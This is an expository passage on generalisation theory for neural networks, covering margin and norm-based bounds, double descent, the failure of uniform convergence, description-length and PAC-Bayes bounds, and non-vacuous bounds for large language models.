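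where $s_\gamma$ is the share of training examples that the function gets wrong or classifies with an output smaller than $\gamma$ in size. A class with infinite VC-dimension can therefore still have a guarantee, as long as training produces outputs well away from zero.

The constants are large. Even in the best case for linear functions, with $\gamma = R$, the estimate for $D$ is 256. With 60,000 examples, the square root is about 1.5, so the bound is vacuous. The square root falls to 0.1 only at about 30 million examples. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) later reduced the constants in such bounds to 9 or 18. Earlier constants had been 1,000 or unstated.

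A bound in van Erven's lecture is also much tighter. It uses Rademacher complexity, and for linear functions with $\|w\| \le B$ it becomes

$$\text{test error} \le s_\gamma + \frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the same best case, with $B = 1$ and 95% confidence, the last two terms add up to 1.4 percentage points.

### The size of the weights instead of their number

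Bartlett applied the theorem to sigmoid networks of any width. If the absolute values of a two-layer network's output weights sum to at most $A$, its fat-shattering dimension is at most of order $A^2p/\gamma^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $p$ is the number of inputs. This bound does not depend on the number of hidden units.

This is because a wide network with small output weights behaves like a much narrower one. Suppose we draw $k$ of its hidden units at random, each with probability proportional to the size of its output weight. We multiply each unit's output by the sign of its output weight, average the results, and multiply by $A$. The expected result is the original network's output. If hidden units have outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the mean squared error is at most $A^2/k$. For $A = 10$, some choice of 400 units therefore has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.5 on the training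 inputs, even if the network has a million hidden units. At scale $\gamma$, the network behaves like one with roughly $A^2/\gamma^2$ hidden units, each with $p$ weights.

Repeating the argument layer by layer gives a bound for deeper networks. If each unit's weights add up to at most $A$ in size and every input number lies between $-B$ and $B$, the fat-shattering dimension of an $L$-layer network is at most of order

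$$\frac{B^2(cA)^{L(L+1)}}{\gamma^{2L}}\,\log p,$$

again up to logarithmic factors, for some constant $c$. Doubling $A$ multiplies this by 64 for two layers and by about a billion for five. The theorem thus shows that the number of weights need not matter, but for deep networks it replaces that number with something that can be far larger.

Bartlett saw the result as support for weight decay and for early stopping, which ends training before the weights grow large. The result does not cover the ReLU networks in the random-label experiments, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because its proof requires activation functions with bounded outputs. A later bound by Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky covers ReLUs by using spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm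 Interpolation*, caution that a network that fits noisy data perfectly may never have small norms of this kind, and norms can also grow with the training set.

### The sharp sample size for real-valued classes

In October 2026 Alon and colleagues extended the sample size known for yes/no classes to functions with values between $-1$ and $1$. They define the scale $\gamma$ as the whole gap between "high" and "low" outputs, twice Bartlett's $\gamma$. If the fat-shattering dimension at this scale is $d$, then

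$$O\left(\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

examples are enough to bring every function's average on the sample within $\gamma + \varepsilon$ of its true average. For every $\gamma$ and $d$, some class needs that many.

If we know the dimension only at scale $\gamma$, we generally cannot guarantee an error below $\gamma$. Suppose a class consists of all functions with values between 0 and 0.099. Its fat-shattering dimension at gap 0.1 is zero, but it includes a function that equals 0.099 on the sample and 0 everywhere else. If inputs practically never repeat, that function's sample average is wrong by 0.099, however large the sample is.

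Earlier results had achieved either the right number of examples or the right error, but not both. In 2025 Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice reached the right number of examples, but with an error of $C\gamma+\varepsilon$ for some constant $C$ above 1. Another result had the right error, but with extra logarithmic factors in the number of examples.

The new theorem gives the amount of data required for a given dimension $d$, but without explicit constants. It doesn't help us find $d$, and for deep networks the difficulty is still in bounding $d$.

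### Structural risk minimisation

Bartlett's theorem fixes $\gamma$ in advance, although we learn the margin only after training. Structural risk minimisation, a method from VC theory, deals with this problem. We arrange function classes in a nested sequence $H_1 \subset H_2 \subset \dots$ of increasing capacity before seeing the data. We then choose the function that minimises training error plus a penalty for its class.

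The classes have to share the allowed failure probability $\delta$ for the guarantee to hold for all of them at once. The $k$th class can receive $\delta/(k(k+1))$, since these shares add up to $\delta$. The table applies the VC bound to 100,000 examples with $\delta = 0.05$ and invented training errors.

| Class | VC-dimension | Training error | Penalty | Guaranteed test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
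| $H_1$ | 10 | 30% | 9.6% | 39.6% |
| $H_2$ | 100 | 8% | 26.3% | 34.3% |
| $H_3$ | 1,000 | 0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The method picks $H_2$. Choosing among three classes adds only 0.03 percentage points to its penalty. The same method works for weights. We can fix the limits $\|w\|^2 \le 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$ before training, compute the norm afterwards, and apply the penalty for the first class that contains the function. Bartlett mentions a version of the margin theorem that holds for all values of $\gamma$ at once.

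*Model Selection and Error Estimation* notes that a penalty that has to work for every data source may be too cautious for the one at hand. This concern led researchers to calculate penalties from the data. Margins raise a related difficulty because the set of functions with a large margin depends on the training inputs. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues, 2002) extends VC theory and structural risk minimisation to classes that depend on the data.

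### Double descent

The trade-off between training error and capacity suggests that test error falls and then rises as a model grows. In many experiments it then falls a second time, a pattern called double descent. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model is just large enough to fit all its training examples.

Van Erven's lecture reproduces a 2019 experiment by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, who trained networks with one hidden layer and ten outputs on 4,000 MNIST images. The threshold came at about 40,000 weights, one for each combination of image and output, which takes only about 50 hidden units. Beyond the threshold, wider networks made fewer mistakes on new images.

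Belkin and colleagues proposed that training roughly picks the function with the smallest norm among those that fit the data. At the threshold, hardly any functions in the class fit, and those that do may need huge weights. A larger class contains more functions that fit, so the smallest norm among them can be lower. They related this to margins, but added that margin theory does not apply to regression and does not predict the second descent.

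### Lee and Cherkassky's explanation

Lee and Cherkassky argue that VC bounds fully explain double descent in classification. In their main experiment, a network learns to tell handwritten 5s from 8s, with 800 training and 2,000 test images. A first layer with fixed random weights turns each image into $N$ features, either ReLUs or waves of random frequency. They train only the linear classifier on top of these features, either as a support vector machine or by least squares. When many least-squares solutions fit equally well, the method returns the one with the smallest norm.

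They estimate the VC-dimension by the margin bound with $R = 1$,

$$d \le \min(\|w\|^2,\,N) + 1,$$

and insert this estimate into Vapnik's bound for low training error. Capacity then has two possible limits. For small $N$, the number of features is the lower one, and the estimate grows with every feature added. For large $N$, the norm takes over and shrinks as $N$ grows.

The resulting curves follow the measured test error closely. With least squares, the peak comes at about 800 features, one for each training image. The support vector machine reaches zero training error at about 100 features and shows no visible first descent on clean labels. Randomly changing some labels increases the norm and makes the second descent shallower. With noisy labels, the best small model beats the large ones, although the second descent is commonly thought to give better results.

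The account also explains why more training data can increase the test error of a model of fixed size. The least-squares threshold moves with the number of examples, so extra data can bring the model closer to the peak.

Lee and Cherkassky then train both layers of a network by stochastic gradient descent and use the squared norm of its output weights as the estimate. At 2,000 hidden units, this norm is 2.3 and the test error is 3.1%, compared with a norm of 3.3 and an error of 3.7% for the random features. They present the estimate as a hypothesis for wide networks on data with little noise, since such networks behave almost like linear classifiers on fixed features.

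### Testing the explanation

Lee and Cherkassky use smaller constants in Vapnik's bound because, they argue, the worst-case values suit heavy-tailed sources. We can check how much the constants matter for least squares with 2,000 features, where $\|w\|^2 = 3.3$ gives $d \le 4.3$. The table uses Lee and Cherkassky's confidence level, about 86% for 800 examples.

| Constants | Status | Largest test error |
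|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | worst case | 17% |
| 3 and 1 | recommended for real data | 11% |
| 1 and 1 | recommended for clean data | 3.8% |

The measured error is 3.7%. The last row matches it closely because Lee and Cherkassky chose the constants by comparing curves with data, and they report that the same constants underestimate the error when labels are noisy. With the worst-case constants, the bound is still well below 50%, so it is informative even without the constants they chose.

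The problem that they measure the norm only after training can also be fixed, because structural risk minimisation allows this with a slightly looser bound. They do invoke this method, ordering the functions with zero training error by norm and describing the second descent as a search for the one with the smallest norm.

The larger problem is that they insert 4.3, an estimate of a fat-shattering dimension, into Vapnik's bound, which is a theorem about VC-dimension. Lee and Cherkassky remark that 4.3 is a fat-shattering dimension, and as explained above, limiting the norm does not lower the VC-dimension of half-spaces. A valid guarantee has to come from a margin theorem. Least squares with zero training error outputs exactly $1$ or $-1$ on every training example, so $\gamma = 1$ and $s_\gamma = 0$ in the Rademacher bound. For a classifier without a constant term, the bound is then 18% at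 95% confidence, or 21% if we also account for reading off the norm after training. Both are close to the 17% in the table.

They hold only if the feature vectors lie in a ball of radius 1. Lee and Cherkassky rescale the features to values between $-1$ and $1$ to meet this condition, but a vector of 2,000 such values can have length up to $\sqrt{2{,}000}$, about 45. The Rademacher bound becomes vacuous once the radius $R$ exceeds about 7.

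Leaving out $R$ can also distort the shape of the curve. Suppose we duplicate every feature and split its weight equally between the two copies. No prediction changes, but $\|w\|^2$ halves. Since $R^2$ doubles, $R^2\|w\|^2$ stays the same, but the capacity estimate halves if we fix $R = 1$. Part of the decline in the norm beyond the threshold may therefore reflect only the larger number of features. A network with a trained hidden layer has the same problem, because multiplying the hidden outputs by ten and dividing the output weights by ten divides this estimate by 100 without changing any prediction.

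Lee and Cherkassky also write that VC-dimension "certainly depends on SGD algorithm". VC-dimension is usually defined for a class of functions, so this can only refer to a smaller class from which training selects its functions. We would then have to say which class that is and bound its capacity.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a solution with a larger norm predicted better. They fitted all MNIST training images exactly with the least-norm solution of a linear model, which had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 while the error halved to 0.6%. They conclude that small norms are only a small part of the explanation. Preprocessing also changes $R$, so the two norms are not comparable and the result does not contradict the margin theory. However, the theory still does not explain the low errors,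 because for a yes/no task with such norms and feature vectors of length 1, the Rademacher bound would be vacuous in both cases.

Lee and Cherkassky's qualitative account holds for linear classifiers on fixed features. Large weights at the threshold and smaller ones beyond it can explain why test error peaks and then falls, and a margin theorem can turn this into a guarantee when $R\|w\|$ is small compared with $\sqrt{n}$. Their extension to trained hidden layers remains a hypothesis. Other researchers also doubt that double descent calls for a new theory, including Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2022) in *Do We Really Need a New Theory to Understand the Double-Descent?*. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reconsider whether the number of parameters is the right measure of complexity.

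### Noisy data and bounds based on the learned function

Bartlett and Long prove a limit on explanations of this kind for linear regression with noisy outputs, where the learner returns the least-norm function that fits all $n$ examples. Their result covers any guarantee calculated only from this function, $n$ and the confidence level, including guarantees based on the function's norm. For some ordinary sources, the function's squared error exceeds the lowest possible by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$, but any such guarantee stays above a fixed constant for most sample sizes.

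The proof compares two sources of data. The first produces new inputs every time, and the least-norm function predicts well on them. The second draws its inputs from a fixed pool whose size is a constant multiple of $n$, so a test input has often appeared exactly once in the training data. The function then repeats the noisy output from that example and predicts badly. Bartlett and Long arrange the noise so that both sources lead to the same distribution of learned functions. A guarantee that depends on the function alone therefore cannot be systematically tighter for the first source, so it must be loose there if it is valid for the second.

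The theorem makes the mild assumption that the guarantee doesn't get much worse when the sample size doubles. It implies that the norm alone cannot, in general, explain why a model that fits noisy data exactly still predicts well, because this also depends on how the inputs are distributed. The theorem concerns squared error, so it does not contradict margin bounds for clean digit images.

### Networks with many weights and a low VC-dimension

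Wang and Scott instead design a network whose VC-dimension is low without any restriction on the size of its weights. The input passes through $k$ threshold units, each of which outputs one of two values depending on which side of a hyperplane the input lies. A second network, which can be of any size, turns these $k$ binary outputs into a label. They call the architecture partially quantised because the signals between the two parts have only two possible values.

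The hyperplanes cut the input space into cells, and all inputs in a cell get the same label. Three lines in the plane, for instance, make at most seven cells. If the hyperplanes depend on only $r$ combinations of the $p$ input numbers, with $r \le k$, there are at most

$$K = \binom{k}{0} + \binom{k}{1} + \dots + \binom{k}{r}$$

cells. However many weights the second network has, it can only choose a label for each cell.

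Wang and Scott turn this into a sample compression scheme. To reconstruct a classifier that is correct on the whole training set, it is enough to keep $k(p+1)$ examples that determine the hyperplanes, some extra bits that record which hyperplane each of them constrains and on which side it lies, and one example from each occupied cell. The size of such a scheme limits the VC-dimension, which is therefore at most

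$$8\bigl(k(p+1)(2 + \lceil\log_2 k\rceil) + K\bigr).$$

Fifteen lines divide the plane into at most 121 cells, and the bound is 3,128. A second network with one hidden layer of $2^{15}$ ReLUs can produce every possible table of labels and has at least 491,520 weights. The VC bound can therefore be informative with far fewer examples than weights. This advantage disappears when $r$ is large. With 100 hyperplanes and $r = 10$, the limit on the number of cells is more than 17 trillion.

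The architecture can still learn well despite its low VC-dimension. Suppose the probability of the label 1 changes at a limited rate as the input moves. If $k$ grows like $n^{1/(p+2)}$, a learner that minimises training error over this class approaches the lowest possible test error at a rate of $n^{-1/(p+2)}$, and no method can do so faster for all such sources. With two inputs and a million examples, $k$ is about 32, and a ReLU network that can produce every table would have more than 100 billion weights.

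Wang and Scott used approximate training in their experiments because finding the function with the lowest training error is computationally infeasible. They tested the architecture on 121 standard data sets, with a second network 1,000 units wide. With 15 hyperplanes, the architecture's median accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of two strong full-precision networks, and with 100 hyperplanes the median difference was zero. The result does not apply to the small Inception network, whose VC-dimension is too high for an informative bound.

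## When bounds over a whole class fail, and which measures to use instead

Norm and margin bounds depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. If such a bound explains why a network predicts well, it should at least fall when the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this by training networks on more data.

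### Norm-based bounds that grow with more data

They trained networks with five layers and 1,024 units per layer on MNIST training sets of different sizes $n$. They stopped training once the output for the correct digit exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of the training images, so the margin was the same for every $n$.

The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while two well-known bounds based on spectral norms, including the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, grew as $n^{0.68}$. With 16 times as much training data, the networks made about 70% fewer mistakes on new images, but the bounds became more than six times as large.

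Apart from constants and logarithms, both bounds have the form

$$\frac{(\text{product of the layers' spectral norms}) \times (\text{distance from the starting weights})}{\gamma\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin and the distance is relative to the size of each layer. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, which outweighs the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator.

The result depends on the training settings. The batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update of the weights, matters a great deal:

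| Network | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | $n^{-0.43}$ | $n^{0.68}$ |
| Five layers, batch size 32 | $n^{-0.44}$ | $n^{-0.23}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $n^{-0.35}$ | $n^{-0.07}$ |

In the last two rows the bounds do fall, but more slowly than the test error. With 16,384 training images, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. Choosing a larger $\gamma$ did not solve the problem either. When Nagarajan and Kolter used the median margin, the bounds still grew like $n^{0.48}$, and half the training examples counted as mistakes.

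The ordinary VC bound passes this test. It is vacuous for these networks, but it falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ because the VC-dimension does not change as $n$ grows.

### A linear classifier that memorises noise

These measurements leave open whether a better bound of the same kind could succeed. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore constructed a linear example and proved that no two-sided uniform convergence bound works for it. A two-sided bound limits the difference between training and test error in both directions.

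Each input has a few signal coordinates and $N$ noise coordinates, with $N$ much larger than $n$. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal coordinates are $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$, so they determine the label. The noise coordinates come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $32/N$, so their squares add up to about 32.

The learner starts with all weights at zero. It adds each input with label $1$ to the weights and subtracts each input with label $-1$, which amounts to one step of gradient descent per example. If $z_i$ is the noise in example $i$, the final weights are

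$$w_{\text{signal}} = 2nu, \qquad w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i z_i.$$

The classifier is right when the product of its output and the correct label is positive. The signal always contributes $2nu \cdot 2u = 4$ to this product. The contribution of the noise depends on whether the example was in the training set. For a training example, the sum contains the example's own noise, which contributes about 32. Overlaps with the noise in other examples average zero and have a typical size of $32\sqrt{n/N}$. For 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, this size is about 1.

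| Inputs | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New examples | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training examples with their noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier gets all training examples right and only about 4 in 100,000 new ones wrong. But if we reverse the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set and keep the signal and labels, it gets every one of the changed examples wrong.

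The Rademacher margin bound from the previous section fails here too. The weight vector has length about $6\sqrt{n}$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the bound on the generalisation gap is about 1.9 however many examples there are.

### Why a smaller class does not help

We can try to get a useful bound from uniform convergence by applying it only to the functions that training reaches. We can first discard a set of unlucky samples with total probability at most $\delta$, so that the class contains only the functions learned from the remaining samples. A two-sided bound must then hold for every function in this class on every remaining sample.

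The reversed training set causes trouble because it is an ordinary sample. Noise coordinates are as likely to be positive as negative, so the reversed set $S'$ is exactly as probable as the original set $S$. For a random $S$, consider four possible obstacles:

- We discarded $S$.
- We discarded $S'$.
- The function learned from $S$ has a test error above a small number $\varepsilon$.
- That function gets at least one example in $S'$ right.

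If $N$ is large enough, each of the four events has probability at most $\delta$, so with $\delta = 5\%$, at least 80% of training sets avoid all four. For any such set, the learned function belongs to the class and has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$, but its error on $S'$ is 100%. Since $S'$ is one of the remaining samples, the bound must be at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Every function has its own bad sample, which is extremely improbable. To remove all of these conflicts, we would have to discard one sample from each pair $S$ and $S'$, which is half of all samples. The class cannot be smaller, because it has to contain whatever function training returns.

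Setting the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier with very few parameters, so an ordinary bound would work for it. That bound would not cover the original classifier, and Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem rules out extending it by two-sided uniform convergence.

### The two-sphere experiment

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same behaviour in a network trained in the usual way, by stochastic gradient descent. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres around the origin with radii 1 and 1.1. The network had to decide which sphere a point was on. It had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs, and so about 100 million weights.

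As the number of training points $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. Nagarajan and Kolter then made an altered set by moving every training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and changing its label to match. The new labels were correct, and the altered set had the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in the altered set, even when the set had more than 60,000 points.

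Plots of the decision boundary suggest why. The boundary bulges so far around a training point that the network gives the nearest point on the other sphere the same label, but it usually runs between the spheres around a random new point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but have many tiny irregularities near the training data. These hardly affect the test error, because a new point rarely falls into one.

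The experiment does not show that all networks behave like this. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network made no mistakes on either new points or the altered set, so the argument no longer applied. The network also has to be large compared with the training set. The results leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

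### Does the failure matter if it is in the harmless direction?

In both examples, the problem is a function with low test error and high error on some sample. A guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, a function with low error on the sample and high error on new examples. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) points out that the argument therefore doesn't apply to one-sided bounds. If a learner nearly always returns functions with low test error, a one-sided bound holds trivially for the class of those functions. But defining that class requires already knowing which functions have low test error, so the bound by itself doesn't explain why the learner generalizes.

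In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022), Glasgow, Wei and colleagues avoid this circularity by requiring the same bound to hold for a whole family of sources. In the linear example, the family could contain a source for every direction of the signal. This requirement is reasonable because someone who already knew the direction would not need to learn it. They prove that, under this requirement, one-sided bounds fail as well.

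The linear example shows how this can happen. Reversing a training set's signal instead of its noise gives a typical sample from the source with signal direction $-u$, so the class must contain the function learned from that sample. On the original training set, this function's signal part contributes $-4$ and its memorised noise contributes 32, for a total of 28, so it makes no mistakes there. On new examples from the original source, only the $-4$ remains and the function gets nearly all of them wrong, which is the failure a one-sided bound has to exclude.

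### Margins close to the maximum

Glasgow and colleagues also prove that if the signal is strong enough compared with the noise, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the largest possible has almost no test error. They prove this for linear classifiers and for a two-layer network. In the network's task, the inputs cluster around the two ends of each of two perpendicular axes, and the label depends on which axis the input belongs to. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to be at least some constant times the number of training examples.

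For some signal strengths, these classifiers predict well even though uniform convergence fails. Each has a useful signal part and a part that memorises noise. A nearly maximal margin guarantees that the signal part is large enough to decide the label of a new example.

A margin that is merely large gives no such guarantee. In the linear example, the classifier above has about the largest possible margin for its weight length, if we ignore the small overlaps between different examples' noise. A classifier that uses only the memorised noise reaches about 94% of this margin but does no better than chance on new examples. The classifier with the reversed signal reaches about 78% and is almost always wrong on new examples.

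Standard margin bounds cannot reproduce such a sharp change because they scale with an inverse power of the margin, so a small reduction in the margin raises them only slightly. Glasgow and colleagues' result matters for training because gradient descent on common loss functions tends towards a maximal margin, at least for linear classifiers. But their theorem covers only two artificial tasks, and a practitioner would rarely know how close a deep network's margin is to the maximum.

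### Bounds for functions that fit the data exactly

Zhou and colleagues recover a useful form of uniform convergence in linear regression with noisy outputs. Their inputs have a fixed number of signal coordinates and a huge number of "junk" coordinates, which do not affect the output. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$, so no predictor can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$. The least-norm function that fits all $n$ training examples exactly approaches this error as $n$ grows, because the junk coordinates absorb the noise and have almost no effect on new predictions.

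Two-sided uniform convergence cannot show this. Over all functions whose norm is at most that of the least-norm fit, the largest gap between training and test error grows without limit. Restricting the class to functions that the learner typically returns still leaves a gap of at least $3\sigma^2$.

The number 3 is easiest to see when there is no signal. If we reverse the junk coordinates of the training set, the function learned from the reversed set predicts $-y$ where the original output is $y$. Its error on the original set is therefore the average of $(2y)^2$, or $4\sigma^2$. Its test error is close to $\sigma^2$, so the two errors differ by about $3\sigma^2$.

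Zhou and colleagues then consider only functions that fit the actual training set exactly. This excludes the troublesome functions, whose training errors are high. Among the exact fits whose norm is at most $\alpha$ times the minimum, the largest test error approaches

$$\alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this gives the right answer for the least-norm fit. A function whose norm is 10% above the minimum has an error of at most about $1.21\sigma^2$, so training does not have to find the exact minimum.

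Learning theorists have used uniform convergence over functions with zero training error since the 1980s, and the sharper VC bound for low training error uses the same idea. It is difficult to apply here because the bound needs a constant factor of exactly 1. An earlier general bound has the right form, but its proof gives a factor of $200{,}000\log^3 n$. Zhou and colleagues obtain the factor of 1 by using detailed knowledge of the data source, including that its inputs are normally distributed.

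### Bounding a simpler substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, leave the learned function $h$ outside the class altogether. They choose a simpler substitute $Q$ that behaves similarly and split the generalisation gap of $h$ into three parts:

$$\bigl[\text{test}(h)-\text{test}(Q)\bigr] + \bigl[\text{test}(Q)-\text{training}(Q)\bigr] + \bigl[\text{training}(Q)-\text{training}(h)\bigr].$$

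Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part. The other two parts measure how closely the substitute matches the original, and bounding them needs a separate argument.

One example uses strings of $2d$ bits, labeled by whether ones or zeros are in the majority. The learner returns a function that follows the correct rule, except that it mislabels any string that is the exact opposite of a training string, with every bit reversed, unless that string is also in the training set. With $n$ training strings, its test error is at most $n/2^{2d}$, which is tiny for long strings. But the functions it can return have a VC-dimension of at least $n$, and two-sided uniform convergence fails because each function mislabels the opposites of its training strings.

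Negrea and colleagues build the substitute by discarding the first $k$ bits of every training string and redrawing them at random for each prediction. The substitute then rarely makes the mistake on any particular opposite string, since $k$ random bits would have to match, and this is enough to restore uniform convergence. For 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, discarding 20 bits per string bounds the original learner's average generalisation gap at about 1.4%, and discarding 30 lowers the bound to about 0.001%.

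Negrea and colleagues also apply the method to linear regression, where the substitute is the least-norm fit to the training data after removing the noise from the outputs. Nobody could calculate this fit in practice, but a proof can use it. Uniform convergence explains why the substitute predicts well, and a direct calculation accounts for the effect of the noise. The method depends on finding a suitable substitute, and they do not provide one for an ordinary deep network.

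### Bounds based on description length

Another approach gives each function its own bound instead of using one bound for the whole class. In the simplest version, the bound depends on how briefly we can describe the function.

Before seeing the data, we choose a code that assigns a string of bits to every function we might return. No string may be the beginning of another, so that we can always tell where a description ends. If the description of $h$ has $K(h)$ bits, this condition implies

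$$\sum_h 2^{-K(h)} \le 1.$$

As in structural risk minimisation, we divide up the allowed failure probability $\delta$, but here each function $h$ gets its own share, $\delta\,2^{-K(h)}$. Setting Hoeffding's bound $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to this share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\text{test error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for all functions at once, so we can choose $h$ after seeing the data.

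For 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the limits on the generalisation gap are:

| Length of the description | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 7.6 percentage points |
| 10,000 bits | 24 points |
| 100,000 bits | 76 points |
| 2,515,232 bits (the example network at 32 bits per weight) | vacuous |

To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, the description can be at most about 1,700 bits long, or one bit for about every 45 weights in the example network. A network with few nonzero weights can come close. Suppose only 100 of the 78,601 weights are nonzero and each takes 8 bits. Listing their positions takes about 1,100 bits and their values take 800, so with a few more bits for the number of nonzero weights, the limit on the gap is about 10.5 points. We can train such a sparse network to find out whether it classifies the training images well.

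If every function in a finite class has a description of the same length, we recover the usual bound with $\log_2|H|$ bits. A code with unequal lengths favours some functions without excluding the others. Even if the class is large enough to fit random labels, the bound is small if training returns a function with a short description. The random-label experiments do not rule out such bounds, because a network trained on true labels may have a short description even though one that has memorised random labels needs a long one.

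The preference must not depend on the training data. If we chose the code after seeing the data, we could give any learned function a one-bit description and get a good bound for it, even if it generalized badly.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result also limits description-length bounds. Hoeffding's inequality bounds deviations in both directions, so the same code gives a two-sided bound. In their linear example, that bound must be close to 1 for most learned classifiers, because each one misclassifies every example in its reversed training set. No code chosen in advance can therefore describe most of these classifiers in fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. To get a useful bound, we first have to remove the memorised noise, and the bound then applies to the simplified classifier.

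### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the code with a probability distribution $P$ over functions, called the prior, which we also choose before seeing the data. Training produces a second distribution $Q$. To classify an input, we draw a function at random from $Q$ and use the label it assigns. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(Q\|P)$, which is small if $Q$ stays close to the prior. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one function $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, so a function with low prior probability has a large penalty, just like one with a long description.

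Let $a$ be the average training error under $Q$ and $b$ the average test error. In the form that Nagarajan and Kolter use, the bound states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \le \frac{\text{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

For neural networks, a common choice is to add random noise to the weights. Suppose the prior centres on the starting weights and $Q$ centres on the trained weights, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$ in both. The divergence is then

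$$\text{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{(\text{distance between the two sets of weights})^2}{2s^2}.$$

With a distance of 10 and $s = 0.1$, the divergence is 5,000, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. If the average training error on 60,000 examples is 2%, the bound on the average test error is about 13%.

A network that tolerates more noise in its weights has a smaller penalty, because we do not need to specify the weights as precisely. This is one reason researchers look for flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training error. But the divergence in this penalty can grow with the number of training examples $n$. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. With a fixed amount of noise, the divergence would then grow at least as fast as $n^{0.8}$, so after dividing by $n$ it would shrink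 slowly, no faster than $n^{-0.2}$.

The guarantee applies to the randomised network. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that two standard ways of converting it into a guarantee for a single network without noise both give large bounds in their linear example, even when the test error is negligible. Their survey of earlier bounds shows the same trade-off in practice. Researchers had obtained non-vacuous bounds for MNIST and even ImageNet, but only after optimising or compressing the networks or adding noise to them. The bounds for unmodified deep networks were large.

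### Bounds for language models

In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used description length to calculate the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained large language models. They restricted training to a small number of adjustable directions in weight space, so that each model had a short description. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds. But the strong compression made the models produce poor text.

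That work treated each document as one training example. In a second paper the same year, Lotfi and colleagues counted each token instead, which gave a much larger sample. The tokens in a text are not independent, so the paper replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a version for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. The larger sample allowed much longer descriptions, and they obtained non-vacuous bounds for compressed models with up to 70 billion weights that still wrote good text.

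The simple formula above cannot explain why larger models do better. A common rule for using a fixed amount of computation is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. At 4 bits per weight, describing the model takes 0.2 bits per token, whatever its size. If tokens were independent, the limit on the gap in error rates would be about 26 percentage points for both small and large models.

In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues derived a bound that also accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. It depends on the number of weights per token, the variation in the loss, and the accuracy lost by rounding the weights. As models and data grow together, the first stays constant and the other two shrink, so the bound improves. It limits the gap between training and test performance on text from the same source, so it doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are true or that the model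 can handle a new kind of task.

### Do complexity measures predict which network does better?

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. In a 2020 conference paper, Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks to the same low loss, varying depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and the optimisation method. They then compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap.

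The study's basic score was Kendall's rank correlation. It is 1 if a measure puts every pair of networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps, 0 if the measure does no better than chance, and −1 if it gets every pair in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, a measure based on VC-dimension scored about −0.25. This measure cannot distinguish networks that differ only in their training settings. It also rises with depth, whereas the deeper networks in this study usually had smaller gaps.

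Many norm-based measures also had negative scores. Measures of sharpness did best, and one scored about 0.48, which still means that about one pair in four is in the wrong order. Sharpness is how much a small change to the weights can increase the training error, and the best versions measured the change relative to the size of each weight. Their success fits the PAC-Bayes account, in which a network that tolerates noise has a small penalty.

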